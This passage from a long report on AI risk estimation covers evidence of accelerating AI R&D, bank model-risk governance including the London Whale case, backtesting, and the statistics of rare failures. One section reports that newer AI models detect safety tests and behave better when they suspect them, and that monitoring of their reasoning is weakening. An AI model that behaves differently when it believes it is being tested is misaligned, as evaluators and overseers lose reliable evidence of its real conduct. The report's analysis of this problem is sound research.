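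That interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. METR's overall judgement is a doubling of speed on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how far that evidence supports these judgements.

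The range matters a great deal to a risk modeller. Suppose incidents had been doubling every six months, and their growth then sped up by the same factor as the index. Next year's average would be 4.6 times last year's if the factor were 1.1, 14 times if it were 1.9, and 56 times if it were 2.9.

It is also unclear whether this break was a one-time jump, a change in slope, or both. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by growth at the old pace, but argues that the scores of unreleased models rule this out. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), dprkay found that the data also fit a jump with the arrival of Anthropic's Mythos models plus a smaller change in slope, to 1.63 times the earlier one. A modeller can account for a pure jump by correcting the starting level once, but if the slope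 has changed, a forecast that keeps the old growth rate gets worse every month.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread on the forum LessWrong that began in 2024, offers a rival explanation. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length, and then stayed at the new pace. Anthropic may have had the same one-off speed-up a year later. If so, the break is real but gives less reason to expect another one. Research by Epoch AI, the organisation behind the original index, also found an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models. One of its measures showed no acceleration, but that measure allows AI models only five attempts at submitting working code, with no outside tools, a setup that recent training has not focused on.

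OpenAI's data on pretraining loss show a much sharper break. Pretraining loss measures how badly an AI model predicts text before developers train it for particular tasks, so lower is better. Pachocki (2026) published the company's record in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The figures cover 13 models, all tested on the same set of OpenAI's own code. The fitted line falls by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as steep.

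Only a few models determine the steeper line. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the test set is small and that OpenAI changed how its models split text into units, which can affect the scores. gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. If so, the slow years before the break were unusual, and neither slope reliably predicts next year's progress.

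Loss also misses part of what makes an AI model capable. It was nearly the same for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Conversely, OpenAI's loss shows a break that does not appear in two broader capability indices, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively suggests that this is because models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

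Pachocki proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on loss. Danielsson's warning applies to this proposal because a company that reached the limit could put more effort into reinforcement learning and keep improving its models while the loss stayed the same. The past relationship between loss and capability would then break down because the limit relied on it.

### Behaviour in tests and behaviour in use

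Using test results to predict real use similarly assumes that an AI model will behave the same way in both settings. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would otherwise. OpenAI has said that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Unrealistic data or tool responses can reveal that a task is a test.

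As in the earlier safeguard example, 3,000 tests of an AI model without a failure suggest a failure rate below about 0.1% if the tests resemble real use. But if the model suspects it is being tested in 90% of the tests and always behaves well when it does, only the other 300 are informative, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 1%.

If an AI model often suspects it is being tested, that does not by itself show that the test results are wrong. The model may mention the possibility of a test and then act as it would have anyway, or it may be just as suspicious of real users. Testers need to compare its behaviour when it suspects a test and when it does not, which becomes harder as unsuspicious cases become rare.

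Developers can also monitor an AI model in use, typically by having another AI model review its actions and written reasoning. This check may be getting less reliable too. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports signs from pre-release tests that several properties that this monitoring depends on are weakening.

Capability tests may err in the opposite direction. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the length of tasks that benchmark scores imply AI models can complete with data from work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based lengths were 33 times those at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. The comparison is rough, because employees may give AI models messier tasks than benchmarks contain. But a risk model that estimates attackers' abilities from benchmarks and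 the AI model's behaviour from safety tests could overstate what attackers can do and understate the danger from the AI model's own behaviour.

### Expiry dates, triggers and scenarios

The simplest protection against drift is to give each estimate an expiry date, after which nobody may use it without renewing it. The modeller can derive the date from the expected growth in risk. If the risk doubles every d months and users can tolerate an estimate that is too low by a factor of k, the estimate lasts d × log₂ k months. With a tolerance of 1.5, it lasts three and a half months if the risk doubles every six months and a little over two if it doubles every four, so an annual report would be out of date for most of the year.

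An expiry condition can also refer to the AI model. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes Anthropic's argument that its assessment of two Claude models would also apply to future models within a stated scope. This spares the company from repeating the assessment for minor releases, but someone has to notice when a new model falls outside the scope.

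A jump can happen the day after a review, so an estimate also needs update triggers, which are events that require a new estimate immediately. Suppose a risk model predicts 50 independent incidents a year, and the trigger is ten or more in one month. If the prediction is right, the trigger will go off by chance about once in eight years. If the true rate has doubled, it will go off in about one month in three, so the typical delay is a few months. A lower threshold would detect an increase sooner but cause more false alarms.

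Incident counts can't serve as triggers for a catastrophe that has never happened, so triggers for such risks have to rely on earlier signs, such as a capability score or a successful attack on a safeguard. People can disagree about whether the sign has appeared. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The log of assumptions kept with a risk model can record the trigger and who decides whether it has been met.

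Modellers can also replace a fixed parameter with one that changes over time. If they give a 70% chance to the parameter doubling every six months and a 30% chance to it doubling every four, its expected value after a year is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 8, or 5.2 times its starting value. Jackson and colleagues point out that a standard Bayesian network can't contain feedback loops. Modellers can get around this by repeating the network for each period, so that attacks in one quarter influence defences in the next, but they then have to estimate many more probabilities. Fresh data may also be scarce. Jackson and colleagues expect that attacks made without AI will become harder to identify, and that researchers may then have to measure the effect of AI in trials with recruited participants.

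Frequent updating creates a problem when many people act on the result. The ten banks in the earlier example sold together because their risk figures had risen together. Stressed value at risk is steadier because the crisis year stays in the calculation during calm times. An AI developer could similarly keep a few severe scenarios in every estimate, such as the theft of an AI model or a growth rate twice the recent one. The developer would have to invent these scenarios, since AI has had no equivalent of 2008 to provide data. The developer should report each scenario's result separately, because averaging would hide the severe ones, as it hid the last row of Lehman's table.

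### Defenders adapt too

Extrapolating a rising threat can also overstate the risk. If attempts quadruple in a year while better defences cut the success rate to a quarter of what it was, the expected number of successful attacks stays the same. A modeller who updates the number of attempts but not the success rate would get an estimate four times too high.

Card fraud in the United Kingdom shows how large the error from extrapolating a trend can be. According to the card industry's figures, losses rose from £427 million in 2006 to £610 million in 2008. Three more years at that growth rate would have taken them above £1 billion. Instead they fell to £341 million by 2011, as banks improved their fraud detection, online shops added checks and more countries adopted chip cards.

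AI can also speed up defence, for example by finding software flaws before attackers do. Righetti's estimate assumes that nobody adds safeguards, so it will prove too high if people respond to it by adding them. But defenders often start only after losses have mounted, and Murray and colleagues expect attackers to adopt AI faster. If a risk model has separate growth rates for attack and defence, and a stated delay between them, critics can at least dispute those numbers.

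## How banks govern the models they rely on

Criticism of an assumption changes an estimate only if someone has to act on it. In April 2011, after the losses on mortgage securities described earlier, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, set out how a bank should require someone to act on such criticism. Their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which bankers usually call SR 11-7 after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter, covered every model a bank used, including those that priced loans or valued securities. It stayed in place until April 2026.

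### Development, validation and governance

The agencies defined a model as any quantitative method that uses theories, techniques and assumptions from statistics, economics, finance or mathematics to turn data into numerical estimates. A model has an input part, a calculation, and a reporting part that translates the result for its users. Including the reporting part matters because an assumption can be left out after the calculation, as happened when Axios summarized Noetel's survey without the $100 billion alternative.

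The guidance assigns building a model, validating it and governing its use to different people. Developers state the model's purpose, test the model and document it well enough for an outsider to understand its limits. Validators should neither build nor use the model, and should have no stake in whether it passes. The board and senior managers set the policy, make someone accountable for each model, and give control staff the authority to restrict its use. Internal auditors check whether this arrangement works, without repeating the validation.

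If validators find significant deficiencies in a model, the bank should stop using it, or use it only under very tight constraints, until the deficiencies are fixed. When validators can't do their work because there is too little data, as with every estimate of a catastrophe that has never happened, the bank should record that fact, tell the model's users and senior managers, and add other controls.

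The central idea in bank model governance is "effective challenge", which the Federal Reserve and OCC describe as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can bring about changes. These people need the incentive to criticize a model, the competence to follow its mathematics, and enough influence that managers can't ignore them. A model's own users rarely object to a result that benefits them, so the agencies expected little challenge from them. The agencies suggested judging validators' influence partly by whether the bank had changed models because of their findings.

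A bank should also keep an inventory of all its models, including those in development or recently retired. Each entry lists the model's purpose, any restrictions on its use, its inputs and their sources, the people responsible, and the dates of past and planned validations. It also gives how long the bank expects the model to remain valid, the kind of expiry date discussed earlier. An inventory can show that several models share an input. An inventory of SaferAI's nine cyber risk models would show that all nine depend on the same two benchmarks and eight on the same language model, so one bad input could distort most of the results.

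### The three parts of validation

Validators first examine whether the model is conceptually sound. They read the developers' evidence, compare the design with alternative theories, and vary the inputs to see how much the output changes. However, varying the inputs doesn't test assumptions built into the model's structure. In the earlier example of 50 attempted attacks, a validator could try every plausible value for the three success rates and never learn that the same attackers might succeed at all three steps. The calculation treats the steps as independent whatever the rates are, so testing that assumption requires a second calculation with a different structure.

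The second part, ongoing monitoring, starts when the bank begins to use the model. Staff check that the data and code are still correct, compare the results with those of other models, and track overrides, which are cases where someone sets the model's answer aside. Frequent overrides suggest that the model needs revision. The agencies wanted each model reviewed at least once a year.

Outcomes analysis, the third part, compares the model's results with what happened, for example by backtesting. If the model relies on expert judgement, this comparison also tests the experts. The agencies recognised that it takes years to collect enough outcomes to test models with long horizons, and asked for early-warning measures in the meantime.

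The guidance also discourages banks from using conservative estimates as a substitute for validation. Choosing an extreme point on a distribution isn't cautious if the distribution is wrong. On a Gaussian curve, moving from the 99% to the 99.9% level raises the loss from 2.3 to 3.1 standard deviations. Under the Student t distribution used earlier, the 99.9% loss is 5.9 standard deviations, so the Gaussian figure is about half the size it should be.

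### The London Whale

Ten months after the guidance came out, JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, approved a new value-at-risk model that halved the reported risk of its chief investment office. One of the office's portfolios later lost at least $6.2 billion. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, a March 2013 report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, reconstructs the case. The bank published its own inquiry in January 2013.

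The office invested the bank's surplus deposits, and the portfolio consisted of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies default. Competitors called the trader behind the largest positions the London Whale. In January 2012, the office exceeded its own value-at-risk limit and pushed the whole bank above its limit of $125 million for four days in a row. Senior managers briefly raised the bank's limit to $140 million, expecting a new model to lower the office's figure. On 30 January, the bank's Model Review Group approved that model, and the office's reported value at risk fell from $132 million to $66 million. According to Mother Jones' *I Can’t Keep This Going*, approval for the changes in how the bank measured risk went all the way up to the chief executive, Jamie Dimon.

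As in the guidance, one team built the model and another reviewed it. But the developer worked for the office whose risk the model measured, and had never built a value-at-risk model. The bank's inquiry found that the office had pressed for quick approval and that the reviewers had required only limited backtesting. The reviewers knew that staff copied data by hand between the model's spreadsheets, but approved it on the understanding that the office would automate the process. The office had not done so by the time the losses came.

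One of the spreadsheets contained a simple mistake. The developer wanted to measure each change in a rate relative to the average of the old and new values:

relative change = (new − old) / [(new + old) / 2]

The spreadsheet divided the change in each rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the correct result is 10/105, or 9.5%, but the spreadsheet gives 10/210, or 4.8%. This halves every change, so it also halves the measured volatility of those rates.

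GlobalCapital's *VaR Model Errors Masked Derivatives Losses, Says JPMorgan* reports that the bank's inquiry blamed a series of operational errors in the new model for masking the losses. The errors are only part of the explanation, because the office already wanted a lower figure before anyone discovered the mistake, and a model that wrongly doubled its risk would probably have met more resistance. The lower figure also ended the breach of the limit, and the portfolio's net face value kept growing, from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion by the end of March.

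In February, another measure projected that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion, but a key risk manager dismissed this as "garbage", according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's news summary *Senate Panel Says JPMorgan Misled Regulators and Investors Ignored Risks*. The OCC also received reports showing that the bank had broken its risk limits hundreds of times. Mother Jones reports that OCC officials told the Senate they had concentrated on parts of the bank they considered riskier, and that one agreed the new risk measures should have been a red flag. The Senate report criticised the OCC for failing to discover and properly investigate the trades, according to the Los Angeles Times (2013).

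In May 2012, the bank withdrew the new model and revised the office's average value at risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. The old model would have kept the office above its limit, and that breach was supposed to make the office reduce its positions. Even the corrected figure would not have predicted the loss, because value at risk describes a single day in fairly normal markets. The $6.2 billion loss was 47 times the $132 million that the old model showed in January.

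The 2011 guidance had warned that spreadsheets are "particularly prone to model risk" and that users rarely challenge favourable results. JPMorgan's reviewers were able to apply both warnings, but they lacked the influence to delay a model that the office wanted quickly.

### Evidence that banks report too little risk

Banks have a reason to report low risk figures. Regulators require a bank to fund part of its assets with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses before they reach depositors. Large banks may use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. A bank that reports more risk must hold more capital, which many banks regard as expensive.

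Before the financial crisis, trading rules required banks to hold capital of roughly three times their reported value at risk, and repeated backtesting failures could raise the multiple to four. Even at the highest multiple, a bank that reported half its true value at risk would have needed a third less capital than if it had reported accurately (4 × ½ = 2, instead of 3). The main deterrent was supervisors' power to withdraw permission to use the model.

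In *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (2017), Taylor Begley, Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Kuncheng Zheng looked for signs of underreporting at large banks in the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2012. They counted the days on which a bank's trading losses exceeded its reported value at risk. If a bank's 99% value at risk is accurate, there should be about 0.6 such days in a quarter with 63 trading days. When a bank's equity capital fell, it had substantially more of them in the following quarter. The effect was especially strong when the financial system was under stress, and at banks with large trading operations.

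Turbulent markets can reduce a bank's capital, and they also make honestly built models based on calmer data too optimistic. The researchers therefore used a threshold in the Basel rules at which the expected benefit of under-reporting changes abruptly, but there is no reason for market conditions to change. The results around the threshold also suggested that the banks were trying to save capital.

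In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied German bank loans. In 2007, Germany introduced capital rules based on banks' own models, and banks moved their loan portfolios to them in stages. During the transition, a bank could have some loans under the new rules and others under the older ones, which didn't depend on its own estimates. The researchers could therefore compare the two groups within the same bank and under the same economic conditions.

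In the working-paper version, the banks' reported default probabilities were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below actual default rates. Under the Basel formula for a typical company loan, reporting a 1% chance of default instead of 2% reduces the required capital by about a fifth. Loans made under the model-based rules had higher default and loss rates than other loans, yet the rules required less capital for them. Banks charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests they knew about the extra risk and left it out of the figures they gave regulators.

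A third design compares different banks' estimates of default risk for the same borrower. In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (2018), Matthew Plosser and João Santos did this for American loans shared by several banks and found that banks with less capital tended to report lower default probabilities. None of these studies can show that a particular employee cheated, because a modeller can produce the same pattern by repeatedly choosing the convenient option among several defensible data periods or methods.

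### Capital floors

Regulators responded partly by limiting how much a bank can gain from its own model. In 2013, the Basel Committee asked 32 banks to assess the same hypothetical loans. It found that differences between their models could move some banks' capital ratios up to two percentage points above or below a 10% benchmark. In 2017, the committee agreed on an output floor. A bank's risk-weighted assets, the total used to set its capital requirement, must be at least 72.5% of the figure that standard formulas produce.

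Suppose the standard formulas give a bank $100 billion of risk-weighted assets and its own model gives $50 billion. At a minimum capital ratio of 8%, the bank would need $8 billion of capital under the formulas and $4 billion under its model. The floor raises the model-based requirement to $5.8 billion, so the bank gains nothing by making its model even more optimistic. The European Union began phasing in the floor in 2025. American law already required the largest banks to meet two capital requirements, one based on standard formulas and one based on their own models.

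A floor doesn't make the model more accurate, and it penalises a bank whose loans really are very safe. It may also encourage the bank to replace them with riskier loans for which the standard formula requires the same capital. Regulators accepted these drawbacks because they no longer trusted validation alone to ensure the figures were reliable. A floor also requires a standard formula that most people accept as a rough measure of the risk, and none exists for the chance that an AI model helps someone start an epidemic.

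### The 2026 revision

On 17 April 2026, the American agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also be relevant to smaller banks with many complex models. Its main theme is that a bank should put more effort into managing its more important models.

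A model's importance, or "materiality", depends on its exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output affects, which a bank might measure by the size of a loan portfolio. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for, and meeting regulatory requirements or managing financial risk counts as more serious than most other uses. For an immaterial model, a bank may only need to record that it exists, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material.

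The agencies also ask banks to assess model risk in aggregate, because models that share assumptions, data or methods can fail together. This is the common-cause problem from the section on independence, applied to the models themselves. The 2011 guidance contained almost the same wording.

The agencies loosened several other expectations. They dropped the annual review, and the timing of validation now depends on the model and how the bank uses it. A bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validation is complete if it monitors the model's limits more closely and adds controls. JPMorgan's investment office would probably have claimed such a need in January 2012. The agencies still call for independent challenge, but now say that the quality of validation depends on its rigour, regardless of the bank's organisational structure.

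The Federal Reserve says supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow the guidance. This is a smaller change than it appears, because the 2011 guidance wasn't law either, and rules adopted in 2021 already barred examiners from criticising banks solely for not complying with guidance. Supervisors can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. But validators inside banks have lost a useful argument, since colleagues can now cite the Federal Reserve's own statement that the guidance is optional.

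The new guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some autonomy. Other kinds of AI remain covered. The agencies call the two excluded kinds "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave each bank to choose suitable controls for them. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announces an upcoming request for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

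### What counts as a model

The change to the definition of a model matters most for AI risk estimates. In 2011, the agencies expressly included methods with inputs "partially or wholly qualitative or based on expert judgment", as long as the output was a number. The 2026 definition omits that sentence. It defines a model as a "complex quantitative method" that applies statistical, economic or financial theories, and it excludes "simple arithmetic calculations, such as those found within spreadsheets". The agencies also removed mathematical theories from the list, along with the words "techniques, and assumptions".

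A calculation that relies on expert judgement can count as a model under the new text, which still recommends outcomes analysis for such models. But many estimates based on expert judgement are simple arithmetic. The earlier example of 50 attempted attacks multiplies five numbers, and it clearly met the 2011 definition of a model but probably doesn't meet the 2026 one. Yet a common cause made its expected loss fifty times as high, so even a very simple calculation can be badly wrong. Ranking models by materiality doesn't solve this problem, because a bank ranks only the calculations it has already recognised as models.

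Without the exclusion, a large bank would have to validate a huge number of spreadsheets, which would take time away from the models whose errors could bankrupt it. JPMorgan's value-at-risk model ran on spreadsheets, but it would still count as a model today because it applied statistical theory. A better test for excluding a calculation might be how much damage an error in it could do.

British and Canadian supervisors set the scope of model risk management differently. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), or SS1/23, took effect in the UK on 17 May 2024. Its definition of a model is close to the 2011 American one, covers inputs based on expert judgement, and allows qualitative output. Under SS1/23, banks should also consider applying the principles to complex rule-based calculations that don't count as models but matter to business decisions.

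SS1/23 applies to banks and other firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with internal models. Each firm must make a senior manager responsible for the whole model risk management framework and update a self-assessment at least once a year. Its model inventory must include each model's assumptions and limitations, such as risks the model doesn't capture. The board should challenge the results of the most important models.

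The rules are still in force, with small changes from April 2026. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Low Impact Amendments Finalisation April 2026* (2026) clarifies that meeting the rules is not a condition for permission to use an internal model. A newly approved firm has 12 months to comply. Firms with such permission now assess their stress-test models against SS1/23 instead of a separate set of principles.

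Canada's guidance is broader still. *Guideline E-23*, from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), defines a model as any application of theoretical, empirical or judgemental assumptions, or of statistical techniques, that processes data to generate results. The guideline covers insurers as well as banks and explicitly includes AI. It takes effect on 1 May 2027. It will replace a 2017 guideline for deposit-taking institutions (Austin and Ariganello, 2026, *Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions New E-23 Model Risk Management*).

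Financial firms had asked for a narrower definition, but OSFI replied in its September 2025 letter on the guideline that it had kept the definition "intentionally broad" and that the same principles apply to generative AI. It also declined to limit its deployment rules to models in continual operation. It warned that a model that produces a single output may be riskier than expected because it runs without the controls of a production system. Most published AI risk estimates come from models of this kind, which researchers build for one report.

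None of these rules applies to an AI developer's own risk estimates, but the table shows how the four definitions would apply to them. Several entries are open to interpretation because supervisors wrote the definitions for other purposes.

| AI risk figure | US, 2011 | US, 2026 | UK | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A product of a few expert estimates | Covered | Probably excluded as simple arithmetic | Covered | Covered |
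| Righetti's simulated range for engineered epidemics | Covered | Unclear, depending on "complex" | Covered | Covered |
| SaferAI's cyber simulations | Covered | Covered, except perhaps the language model that stands in for experts | Covered | Covered |
| The median answer in a survey of experts | Probably covered | Probably excluded | Probably covered | Covered |
| An upper limit on a failure rate, calculated from tests | Covered | Unclear, depending on "complex" | Covered | Covered |
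| A rating of "low" based on a chain of judgements | Excluded, since the output is not a number | Excluded | Probably excluded, since the method is not quantitative | Probably covered |

Anthropic's rating of its own models, the last kind of figure in the table, would therefore fall outside at least the two American definitions. In 2011, the agencies noted that qualitative methods outside their definition should also be subject to rigorous controls. Otherwise, a company could avoid validation by replacing a numerical estimate with a qualitative rating.

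### How well it works, and for whom

The benefits of this governance are hard to measure because when a validator stops a bad model, there is no loss for researchers to count. The public record therefore consists largely of failures. The studies of under-reporting also cover periods that mostly precede SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance, so they can't show that it failed. In the London Whale case, however, a bank with a separate review group still approved a badly flawed model within a year of the guidance.

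Some evidence suggests that strong supervision helps. Mike Mariathasan and Ouarda Merrouche studied 115 banks in 21 OECD countries for *The Manipulation of Basel Risk Weights* (2014). They found that reported risk fell after banks received permission to use their own models, and that it fell more at weakly capitalised banks and where the legal framework for supervision was weak. Countries differ in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the German comparison within banks. The result is consistent with the idea that validators find mistakes more easily than they correct a figure their employer wants to keep low.

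An AI developer could copy many of banks' controls, such as an inventory of assumptions or a reviewer with the authority to reject an estimate, but it would be harder to get the steady supply of outcomes that banks use to test their models. If daily trading results are Gaussian and a bank reports half its true 99% value at risk, losses will exceed the reported figure on about 30 days a year instead of two or three, so an examiner can spot the problem within months. If an AI developer puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% when it is really 1%, ten years without a catastrophe would barely help anyone tell which figure is right, because the chance of that outcome is 99% under the first figure and 90% under the second.

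Capital rules have no close equivalent in AI either. They let researchers measure a bank's motive to under-report risk, and they let supervisors respond to a doubtful model by having the bank hold more capital. An AI developer with a doubtful estimate could set money aside for cyber losses, but money can't compensate for deaths from an epidemic. For such harms, the developer would need stronger safeguards or a delayed release instead. A developer may also have a stronger motive than a bank to produce a low estimate, if the estimate determines whether it can release a product at all.

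Bank supervisors also have the legal power to examine a bank's records, restrict its use of models and impose penalties. In September 2013, regulators in the United States and Britain fined JPMorgan about $920 million over the London Whale. The Senate investigators conducted more than 50 interviews and reviewed 90,000 documents, according to ABI. Evaluators inside AI companies work by agreement with the company, which may withhold evidence from the public, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment.

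## Testing a risk model before the catastrophe has happened

Banks get a new result for outcomes analysis every trading day. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996) introduced a simple test of value-at-risk models, usually called the traffic-light test, which supervisors still use. A bank looks at its last 250 trading days, about a year, and counts the "exceptions", the days on which it lost more than the value at risk it had forecast. At the 99% level, an accurate model should produce two or three.

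### The Basel traffic-light test

The number of exceptions puts the model in a green, amber or red zone. The table takes its probabilities from the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, the current version of the rules.

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Accurate model (1% of days) | True rate 2% | True rate 3% | True rate 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 89% | 44% | 13% | 0.5% |
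| Amber | 5–9 | 11% | 53% | 65% | 19% |
| Red | 10 or more | 0.03% | 3% | 22% | 80% |

A model with twice the permitted rate of exceptions has a 44% chance of staying in the test's green zone for a year. If trading results are Gaussian, such a model understates value at risk by about 12%. Within a year, the test catches large errors, such as reporting half the true value at risk, but often misses small ones.

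No single cut-off would work much better. With a limit of four exceptions, supervisors would wrongly suspect one accurate model in nine, and with a higher limit, more bad models would pass. The committee therefore chose an amber zone, in which the bank can explain itself while its capital requirement rises. The multiplier on that requirement is 1.5 in the green zone, 1.7 at five exceptions and 2 in the red zone.

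The test ignores the size of a loss, so a day on which the bank loses ten times its value at risk counts as one exception. It also assumes that exceptions are independent from day to day, although extreme days tend to cluster.

### What a clean record can prove

A model that predicts the yearly chance of a catastrophe would need 250 years to collect as many outcomes. In practice, the record usually consists of a few years in which nothing happened. The evidence in such a record is easy to calculate. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

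(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 / n

Under the rule of three, if a safeguard has no failures in n trials, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. A developer therefore needs about three million trials without a failure to support a claim that a safeguard fails less than once in a million uses. If one failure occurs, the total rises to about 4.7 million. Ruling out a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe with the same confidence would take 299 catastrophe-free years.

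Even three million trials without a failure provide limited reassurance. Someone who initially considered every failure rate equally likely should then give only about even odds that the next three million will also be free of failures.

The formula also requires independent trials. Suppose a developer writes 3,000 prompts and has an AI model reword each one 1,000 times. If all versions of a prompt succeed or fail together, the developer has only 3,000 independent trials, and the upper limit is one in 1,000 instead of one in a million.

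Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered flight software that must fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour missions. A tester running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would be 114 years, and testers could rarely afford more than ten.

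Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve the problem. Engineers use reliability growth models to predict a program's failure rate from how quickly it has improved during debugging. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach its target failure rate after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years.

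Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. In the testing of one command and control system, total test time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. In some other large systems, a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so testers can't simply carry over the confidence they had before the fix.

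The aviation target of one failure in a billion hours still implies about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years. Littlewood and Strigini consider the target reasonable but conclude that no existing method can show that complex software meets it. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 strongly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level, but also notes how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way. Ashmore (2014) is more hopeful, arguing in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in every case.

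Unlike aircraft makers, AI developers can cheaply run many copies of the system they are testing. At ten seconds per test and 10,000 tests at a time, three million tests take 50 minutes and three billion take 35 days. Making the tests resemble real use is harder. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a failure rate measured in one environment doesn't carry over to another, and that nobody knew how to measure the difference in "stress" between two environments. For an AI model, the environment includes attackers who look for whatever the tests left out. Someone also has to grade three billion answers, and a grader that misses one harmful answer in ten would make the measured failure rate too low.

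### The chance that the argument is wrong

Since nobody can observe a one-in-a-billion risk directly, any such figure rests on an argument. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), the philosophers Toby Ord and Rafaela Hillerbrand and the researcher Anders Sandberg asked how much such a figure is worth if the argument itself may be flawed. One of their cases was the fear that a particle collider could destroy the Earth, which physicists had answered with extremely low probabilities. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then:

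P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A risk report normally gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. The argument can fail because the theory is wrong, the model leaves out something important, or the calculation contains a mistake. In 1954, for example, the American nuclear test Castle Bravo released about 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because the designers had treated one form of lithium in the bomb as inert.

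Suppose a report puts the yearly risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a one-in-1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and that the risk is one in 10,000 if it is. The possibility of a flaw then contributes a risk of one in ten million (0.001 × 0.0001). This makes up almost all of the total risk, which is about 100 times the reported figure. Refining the calculation until it gives one in a trillion would lower the total by only 1%.

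A second argument for the same conclusion helps much more. If the two arguments fail independently, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the total falls to 1.1 in a billion. If the arguments share 10% of their flaws, for instance because both rely on the same data, the total is 11 in a billion.

Critics can object that the added inputs are guesses too. If the risk given a flawed argument is one in 100 million instead of one in 10,000, the second term becomes negligible. If it is one in 100, the total is one in 100,000. The formula doesn't determine which value is right, and the reasoning behind any choice may be flawed too. A flawed argument can also reach a true conclusion or overestimate the risk.

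The objection is a good reason not to publish the total as a new estimate, but it doesn't justify the original one. Anyone who wants others to rely on an estimate of one in a billion has to maintain that the second term is no larger than one in a billion, which is a strong claim about the quality of the argument. The correction matters less for higher estimates. If a report estimates the risk at 1% a year, and there is a 10% chance that its argument is flawed and the true risk is 5%, the total is 1.4%.

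### Sensitivity analysis and reverse stress tests

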